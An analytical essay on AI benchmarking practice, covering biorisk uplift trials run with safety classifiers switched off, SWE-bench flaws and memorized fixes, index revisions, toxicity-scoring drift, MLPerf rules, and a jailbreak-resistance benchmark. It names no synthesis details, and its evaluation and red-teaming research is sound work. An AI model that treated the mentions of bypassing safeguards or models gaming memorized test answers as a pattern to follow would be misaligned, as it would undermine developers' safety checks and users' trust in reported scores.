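The Forum and STREAM conflict mainly over elicitation. STREAM asks developers to describe it in the report, while the Forum would share only general information publicly and keep the details for trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts favour publication. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that publishing the details can be practical, at least for some models. It prints the prompts for its chemistry and biology tests and describes how the model took parts of LAB-Bench with and without tools, with at most five tool calls per question. These details reveal nothing dangerous and let an outsider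 attempt a rerun.

Several items can also move between tiers depending on the results. If a model appears to have crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish only the overall risk level. Some experts want the details published when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. Both positions are sensible, but together they would produce full public accounts of reassuring tests and only brief statements about alarming ones, so a researcher who averaged the published results would underestimate the risk.

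When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's attestation in the report. This works only if the body gets enough access. SecureBio has had unusually good access to OpenAI's models, including "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse requests, and publishes its own full technical report. Even so, it had to trust a statement that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol it tested was representative of the one due for launch.

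Independence is also a matter of degree. SecureBio made the VCT and knows how to run it, so it is well placed to confirm a score but less well placed to judge whether the test measures the right thing. Two of its staff are also among STREAM's eight authors. The field is small, so qualified people with no connection to the tests may be hard to find.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

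By early 2025, o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that it was unclear whether a novice could turn o3's advice into successful laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest of its kind. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

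The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no protocols or technical help. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples.

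Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the forecasts Hong and colleagues quote were 27% with AI and 12% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its result is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

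Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps, out of 22 that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

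Zhang and colleagues tested models from the same period and found a much larger effect on written tests. Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' average. AI multiplied novices' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 7 on the VCT, but by only 1.8 in growing cells, one of the tasks where it seemed to help most. The VCT result is less certain than the trial's because it comes from ten people who alternated between working with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues also work mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, which made the VCT.

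They also write that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate across all the tests, but this headline figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. AI didn't help on every test. In a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, the AI group scored 53.4% and the group without AI scored 58.2%.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and the laboratory. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and participants struggled to get usable help. The second is that physical skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

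The other explanation is that participants didn't get the most out of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks done outside the laboratory. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. If this is the main problem, practice or better software could make AI more useful to novices even if the models don't improve. But heavier AI users in the laboratory trial were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

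A high VCT score is therefore poor evidence that a novice could do the work, while a low score, if genuine, would be fairly good evidence that the model couldn't help much. Because the leading models have passed most of the thresholds, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, but they don't establish it either. OpenAI calls its High rating for Astra precautionary and accepts that further laboratory studies might change it.

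Laboratory trials are too slow to fill the gap before each release. Active Site's results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had newer models. The company Reflection used a quicker method in November. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it compared two groups of novices planning a hazardous procedure, one with help from its model Beam and the other with help from Kimi K3, a model already available. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a successful protocol would need. Beam gave less help than Kimi K3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials.

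Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to existing risk, so Kimi K3 was a reasonable comparison. But if every developer used the last model released as its baseline, risk could rise gradually, because each could show in a small trial that its new model isn't detectably more helpful than the one before.

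## What changing a version does to the results

If someone runs the same model on two versions of a benchmark with the same set-up, any difference in its scores comes from the changes to the benchmark or from chance. The Genome in a Bottle team made this kind of comparison when they scored one set of variant calls against two versions of their benchmark. AI benchmarks change more often, but many revisions change several things at once, which makes differences in scores harder to interpret.

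### The repair of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. Each task starts from a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The reports come from 12 Python projects, whose developers had already fixed the problems. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own solution. A program then runs tests that the model can't see, to check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke.

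The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own fixes, so some tests check for details that aren't in the report. In one task, the report was about a program that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to make the program display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers checked 1,699 of the tasks, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of these tasks in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. It then worked with SWE-bench's creators to release 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

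GPT-4o, running in the best open-source agent software of the time, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. Some of the increase may have come from easier tasks, because fewer than 10% of the new set would take an engineer over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original. But when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, scores still rose within those groups, most clearly in the two easiest. Removing faulty tasks therefore probably explains a good part of the gain.

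The filter also removed some solvable tasks. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o's successes would all have been among the 31.7% that passed, and its score should have risen to about 50%. It scored 33.2%, which implies that it had solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, assuming that the 500 were typical of those that passed. OpenAI accepted that the filter was probably too strict, because the aim was to be confident in the tasks that were kept.

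Scores on different versions of a benchmark can be compared only if the agent software stays the same. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the original tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one early program and 28.3% with a later one. That difference is larger than the effect of the repair on GPT-4o's score.

### How many tasks were flawed

SWE-bench Verified became the main coding benchmark, and developers routinely reported their scores on it when they released models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

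One reason was that OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives this as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so it found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. It didn't check the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions. Those tests could still be too lenient, and auditing only tasks that a model often fails wouldn't reveal that.

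At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the task description never gave. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single problem, but the tests covered three that the developers had fixed together. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

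If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. In one case, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

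OpenAI then looked for contamination more broadly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when GPT-5 gave it only the task's identification number.

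This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It is much weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered. The questioner also had the answers and could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially makers of open models. But OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorized the fixes, and outsiders can read the public tests and judge the flaws themselves.

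The flawed tasks would be fairly easy to deal with, because anyone with a model's task-by-task results could leave out the 82 tasks and recalculate its score without running it again. Recalculating could change the ranking. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, but the first solves 31 of the flawed ones and the second solves only five. On the remaining 418, the first model scores 88.3% and the second 94.5%. Recalculating can't remove contamination, though, because a model may also reproduce fixes for sound tasks from its training data.

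Some evaluators still run the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed" and uses the 484 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own systems. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 tasks (80%) could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6% on the 484, depending on how many of the 16 omitted tasks it solved. Epoch also made major changes to its agent software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after may not be comparable.

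OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement while it worked on new tests. Models questioned in the same way showed fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and none reproduced a complete official fix. But OpenAI reports results on the benchmark's public part, which future models may also see in training. It isn't clear that SWE-bench Pro has taken over the old benchmark's role. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose combined index of model ability many developers cite, lists neither benchmark among its current or retired tests.

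### Reuse, regrade or rerun

Benchmark makers often have reasons to leave a flawed test alone. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that makers want leading labs to adopt their work and don't want to advertise its faults, while users don't want to deal with several versions. Faults are also getting harder to find as tasks grow. The median task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code.

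Terminal-Bench marks changes with semantic versioning, which programmers already use for software. Each task has its own three-part version number, such as 2.1.3, and the part that goes up shows how serious the change is.

| Change | Part that goes up | Example | Old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Third | A correction that doesn't meaningfully affect scores | Reuse |
| Minor | Second | A change to the grading code | Regrade the saved outputs |
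| Major | First | A significant change to the agent's working environment | Rerun the agents |

The benchmark's version number follows the largest change to any of its tasks, so a major change to one task produces a new major version of the whole benchmark. Each leaderboard belongs to a specific version. Software compares the old and new versions to determine how to handle each existing result.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 40 leaderboard entries, and each entry attempted every task five times. That makes 20,000 runs. A new version makes major changes to six tasks and minor changes to ten. The maintainers have to repeat the 6 × 40 × 5 = 1,200 runs on the tasks with major changes and regrade the 10 × 40 × 5 = 2,000 saved outputs from those with minor changes. They can reuse the other 16,800 results. If a run costs $2, the reruns cost $2,400, while repeating everything would cost $40,000.

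Only 16 of the 100 tasks could give different results, so no entry's score can change by more than 16 points. If an entry succeeds half the time on the six rerun tasks, chance alone will typically move its overall score by about 0.8 points, enough to swap the ranks of two nearly tied entries.

Regrading works only if someone has saved everything the grader needs. It also requires the grading code to run separately from the agent, because otherwise a change to the grader could affect what the agent does.

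An entry can't be rerun if the developer has withdrawn its model. In the example, such an entry would lack results for the six tasks with major changes. If it earned 70 points on the other 94, its score on the new version would be somewhere between 70% and 76%, and nobody could say whether it beat an entry with 73%. The maintainers could compare all the entries on the 94 tasks, but that would leave out the six they had just repaired. After five such upgrades, each affecting different tasks, the entry would lack results for 30 tasks and its possible scores would span 30 points.

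A less obvious problem arises if the developer of a model still on sale has changed it without changing its name. The reruns will then test a different model from the reused runs, and the entry's score will combine results from both.

The system also relies on maintainers to judge correctly which changes are patches. A rewording that looks harmless might help one model and not another, and reusing old scores would hide the effect. Maintainers could check by rerunning a few entries on a random sample of patched tasks.

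Terminal-Bench recommends several automatic checks on new and revised tasks. A reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must fail. These checks can catch a broken task before release, but they are less likely to catch a test that rejects a correct but unusual solution. The maintainers expect to find such faults by reading the records of leaderboard runs, so they favour releasing early and revising often.

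The maintainers also plan to drop tasks that have become too easy, which changes scores even if the remaining tasks stay the same. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 76, and the maintainers remove 20 tasks that both solve. The scores fall to 75% and 70%, so the gap grows from four points to five even though neither model has changed.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Terminal-Bench's approach works for one benchmark. A combined index is harder to revise, because its makers may replace whole tests and change their weights.

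Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January, and the top score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. By November, the leading score was 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Readers who compared this with the earlier 73 might wrongly conclude that AI had got worse, because the two scores come from different versions of the index.

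Version 5.0 came out on 27 October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests and gives office work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each.

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |
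| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at the command line | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Physics research problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and false answers | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | No |

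The private tests make up 60% of the weight. For some, the questions are secret, and for others only the answers are. The firm wanted to make it harder for developers to prepare models for the test, a practice people in the industry call "benchmaxxing".

*The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell to ninth place on version 5. It had entered version 4 in fourth place the week before. Pearl quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from three points to 12.

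These figures include Kimi as an open-weight model, but Moonshot hadn't released its weights yet. In IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kimi scores 46 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude.

Kimi may have fallen further behind the leader because it had trained on public test questions and lost its advantage when the questions became private, but this effect would have to be very large. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already doubled the private share of the index to 40% in September, for version 4.2. If version 5 moved only another 20% of the weight from public to private tests, Kimi would have had to fall a further 45 points behind the leader on those tests to widen the overall gap by nine points.

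Kimi's results on individual tests are also evidence against this explanation. On HLE-Diamond, which is public, Kimi scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also public, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%, so Claude Opus 5.5 can't have gained more than 4.4 points on Kimi from that test. The two public tests could therefore account for up to 7.5 of the 12 points.

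Kimi scored 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat both with 28%. If contamination were the main reason Chinese open-weight models score well, they should have done worse on this test.

Contamination could still have contributed. A new public test may be as unfamiliar to a model as a private one, because developers have had little time to train on it. If Kimi had trained on questions from the retired tests, it would have lost that advantage whether or not the new tests were private. Its first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index, could reflect either real strength in that kind of work or better preparation for that test.

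Stephen Hsu, a physicist whom Pearl quotes, thinks that American models are better at mathematics and science because Chinese labs haven't prioritized those subjects. This fits Kimi's weak result on Terminal-Bench-Science. But scientific reasoning already had a quarter of the weight in version 4.0, so his explanation holds only if the new science tests expose weaknesses that the old ones missed. That seems plausible, since the new tests require models to carry out long tasks.

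Changes to the scoring rules may also have mattered. FrontierCode gives a model no credit if its code fails any essential check, and IT之家 describes the standard as whether the project's maintainers would accept the change, so a model could write working code and still score zero. The firm could separate these explanations by replacing one test at a time and publishing the same models' scores after each replacement. It could also measure contamination directly by rebuilding the retired public tests with new questions, as researchers did for ImageNet.

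The smaller updates before version 5 don't separate the causes either. The September update added two tests, dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, corrected errors in an answer key and stopped one test from failing slow but correct code. In the next update, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0 and another test with AutomationBench-AA.

Users have to decide what to do with the old scores. Sebastian Raschka (2026) keeps a public gallery of language models that shows scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. If a model has no published score on version 5.0, the gallery marks it "N/A" instead of converting the old score. This stops readers from comparing scores on different versions, but some older models drop out of the new ranking. The current index was at version 5.0.2 soon after its launch.

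Artificial Analysis also introduced a Progress Index, which puts major models released since November 2022 on one scale. Connecting different tests this way requires some models with scores on both. If five models average 70 on an old test and 50 on a new one, the new test is probably harder. But if those five had been trained on the old questions, the adjustment would overstate how much harder the new test is and raise other models' scores on it too much.

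### What predicts saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common saturation is and which benchmarks it affects. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks.

Their measure compares the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth-best, *s*<sub>5</sub>. First they estimate the uncertainty in the gap between them, where *n* is the number of questions:

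$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The saturation index is then

$$S = e^{-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

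The usual formula for the uncertainty divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. With the usual formula, MATH-500's index would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation. The two formulas produced similar rankings of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

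When the researchers considered all the factors together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions. In the raw figures, the age difference was modest, with about 43% of benchmarks from the past two years saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old. That trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. The sample may understate the difference because the researchers needed recent leaderboard data, and people are less likely to update leaderboards for benchmarks that are no longer informative.

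The result for size is partly built into the measure. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the same five scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. This isn't simply a mistake, because more questions do help to separate models. But the study can't show how much a larger test set helps beyond the effect already in the formula.

Private tests showed no clear advantage in avoiding saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time. Secrecy may also prevent contamination without preventing saturation, since models can reach top scores on a private test by getting better at the task.

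Age largely explained several other apparent differences. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. More frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age. Benchmarks with free answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age, although the researchers caution that age still complicates this comparison.

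A benchmark that regularly replaces its questions may still fail to separate the leading models. LiveBench gets new questions, but its top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%, for an index of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when scores are level but still below the benchmark's ceiling. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index lowered the top score by 23 points, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were nearly tied on it.

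### When a scoring service changes

Scores can also change even when the questions and the models' answers stay the same. RealToxicityPrompts gives a language model the start of a sentence and checks whether the model continues it with offensive text. The Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates the text from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 usually counts as toxic. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the system behind the service without telling users, so the same text could get a different rating later.

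*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by sending the benchmark's original prompts through the service again in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. The benchmark's makers had chosen 25,000 sentences rated 0.75 or more, and only about 5,200 of them were still rated that high.

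They also re-rated the saved outputs of 37 models from Stanford's HELM, which had been running for only about six months. On the main measure, the share of outputs that were toxic, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed position, so at least 11 moved only because other models' scores had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Models Stanford had added recently kept their scores, because the service had rated them after its latest update.

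Copying older scores into a new paper can make a new method look better than it is. One method for making models less offensive had a published toxicity score of 33.2%. Within months of publication, an update to the scoring tool lowered the score for the same outputs to 23.6%. A team that tested an equally good method after the update and compared it with the published 33.2% would have reported an improvement of almost ten points that didn't exist.

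Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rating it again every time a model joins the leaderboard. If the ratings of those texts change, the maintainers should rate all the saved outputs again. Terminal-Bench regrades in the same way after minor changes, but this will soon be impossible with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that the company won't help users move to another one.

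Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They attribute its popularity partly to the fact that it was free and easy to use, and partly to the fact that it let researchers compare their results with earlier work. Some developers also used it to remove toxic text from their training data. A model trained on that data could do well on a Perspective-based test partly because Perspective's scores, including mistaken ones, had helped determine which text it learned from.

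A published archive preserves Perspective's ratings for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use it to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on old text, but not to score a new model on RealToxicityPrompts, because that model will write sentences that Perspective never rated. After December, nobody will be able to check whether a replacement that agrees with Perspective on the archived texts also agrees with it on the output of newer models.

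Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier with both fixed, citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures. They want research organisations to jointly run a replacement funded by several sources. They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data, so that outsiders could keep using the old scoring method. One precedent is Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

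Newer benchmarks have similar weak points. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, at least 30% of the weight comes from answers graded by another language model, and a further 10% depends on the grading server for CritPt. If a developer withdraws one of the grading models, Artificial Analysis can regrade all its saved answers with a new one, but a paper that reported only the old score will have a result that is no longer comparable with the new ones.

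## When governments and standards bodies adopt benchmarks

MLCommons, the non-profit industry consortium that took over Dynabench, can stop people from carelessly quoting scores from MLPerf, its family of tests for AI hardware and software. The people who make an AI benchmark usually can't do this. An MLPerf result measures how fast a computer system trains a model or runs a finished one, and is little guide to how capable the model is.

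### How MLPerf enforces its rules

MLPerf runs in numbered rounds, and its organisers aim to hold two a year for training and two for inference (running a trained model). Under the rules from the time of training version 4.0, they typically freeze the model used in a new test 20 weeks before the deadline, allow only bug fixes from 16 weeks, and finalise the code four weeks before the deadline. Companies submit their code, settings and logs in encrypted files so that rivals can't see their results in advance.

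Review takes about three weeks. Competitors file objections in the first week, a committee decides on them in the second, and companies correct their entries in the third. If the committee can't agree, each company that submitted results has one vote, even on its own entry. The stated justification is a "balance of interests", since the company's competitors vote too. CASP, by contrast, bars assessors from competing in the category they judge. Competitors have the knowledge and motive to find faults in each other's entries. But chip buyers have no vote, and companies that all use the same trick have little reason to object to it.

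The rules also let a company keep its results out of the published table after seeing that it has lost. A summary of the results goes out half an hour after the deadline, and companies can withdraw any of their own results until late in the third week.

The companies that take part also help write the tests. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks employees of Nvidia and the company Krai for leading work on a video-generation test, and employees of Dell and AMD for creating another test. These people know the technology well, but their employers sell products that the tests will compare.

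MLCommons is stricter about how people quote results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a score to name the benchmark version, the system and the organisation that submitted the result. A footnote must give further details, including a result number for reviewed scores. People may compare scores from different versions only if MLCommons lists those versions as compatible, and they must point out differences such as the number of chips. Anyone whose score has not been reviewed must label it "unverified". Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review.

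MLCommons can enforce these rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. It can demand that a company take down a misleading claim within three business days, publicly criticise the company, or ban it from later rounds. No owner enforces such rules for MMLU, so a developer can quote an MMLU score without saying which harness produced it.

Required details such as the number of chips can change how a result looks. In training round 6.1, Google reported that 8,192 of its chips reached the target quality in 1.70 minutes, while 256 Nvidia chips took 31.96 minutes. If both runs trained the same model, Google's cluster was almost 19 times as fast but had 32 times as many chips, so the Nvidia cluster used less total chip time.

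Companies can follow every rule and still give readers a poor comparison. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different models, scenarios and system sizes in version 6.0 of the MLPerf inference benchmark, and that each had promoted the figures that suited it. Outsiders can at least check some of the results. For example, Lee (2026) lists AMD's guide to reproducing its version 6.1 submission.

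### AILuminate

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chat systems give harmful answers. It covers 12 types of hazard and has 24,000 prompts in each language. According to MLCommons, half are practice prompts, and the other half are hidden and used for official results. Developers can use the practice set to improve their systems, but hiding the official prompts makes it harder to prepare for the exact questions. When MLCommons released version 1.0, anyone could download a tenth of the practice set, or about 1,200 prompts, but had to ask for the rest.

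A system's grade depends on how many of its answers break the benchmark's rules, mostly in comparison with a reference system. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference system gave 120 such answers to 12,000 prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 181 to 360 |
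| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 60 to 180 |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times | 12 to 59 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

A chat system that gave 150 bad answers would be graded "Good". If a later version of the benchmark used a safer reference system that gave only 60, the same 150 answers would earn a "Fair". Grades, like percentages, should therefore be reported with a version number. MLCommons bases the reference on fairly small open models that were among the best available for version 1.0, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models, not necessarily safe enough for a school or a clinic.

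The main safety test also covers only single exchanges of one question and one reply, so it can't detect a system that refuses at first but complies after ten messages. MLCommons is careful with unfinished tests. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how well a system resists attempts to get around its safeguards. MLCommons numbered the draft version 0.5 and left the names of the tested models out of the report.

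### NIST's draft and its testing programmes

NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations described at the start, recommends that evaluators define what they want to find out before they select a benchmark. This rules out the common habit of running whichever benchmark is popular. When designing a test, evaluators should consider whether its results will be comparable, whether it resembles real use, and what it costs.

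This voluntary guidance leaves the choice of benchmark to the evaluator. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The national AI institutes still cited the draft in a guide they published in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version since.

Researchers at Princeton University commented that the draft concentrates on what models can do and should give more weight to reliability. The difference between capability and reliability matters most for agents. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt. Both average 80%, but if a company needs a task done correctly five times in a row, the first agent succeeds on 80 of the tasks and the second on about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

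NIST has also gone back to scoring systems itself, as it did for DARPA's speech programmes. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme that began in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers can't see. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scientists can contribute a dataset to learn how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others. NIST has also maintained reference answers for genomics through Genome in a Bottle, but it publishes those.

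NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments around their own needs. This should make the results more relevant to each organisation, but two hospitals that follow the method could produce scores that aren't comparable.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, refers to benchmarks without naming one. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other indicators. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

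The only specific measure in Article 51 is the amount of computing used in training. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The amount of computing is a crude guide to what a model can do, but unlike benchmark questions, it can't leak into training data, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Article 51 also lets the Commission adjust the threshold and add to the benchmarks and indicators without a new law. The Commission could therefore give a particular benchmark legal force, which neither NIST nor MLCommons can do.

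A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a score should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, give some indication of behaviour outside the test, and be repeatable by another evaluator. The code lists benchmarks among several methods, including adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people, but it doesn't name a specific benchmark.

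Developers of high-risk systems have more time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A benchmark written into one of these standards would therefore be close to compulsory, although companies could in principle prove compliance another way.

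### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI institutes have run the same tests together to find out whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers assessed the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

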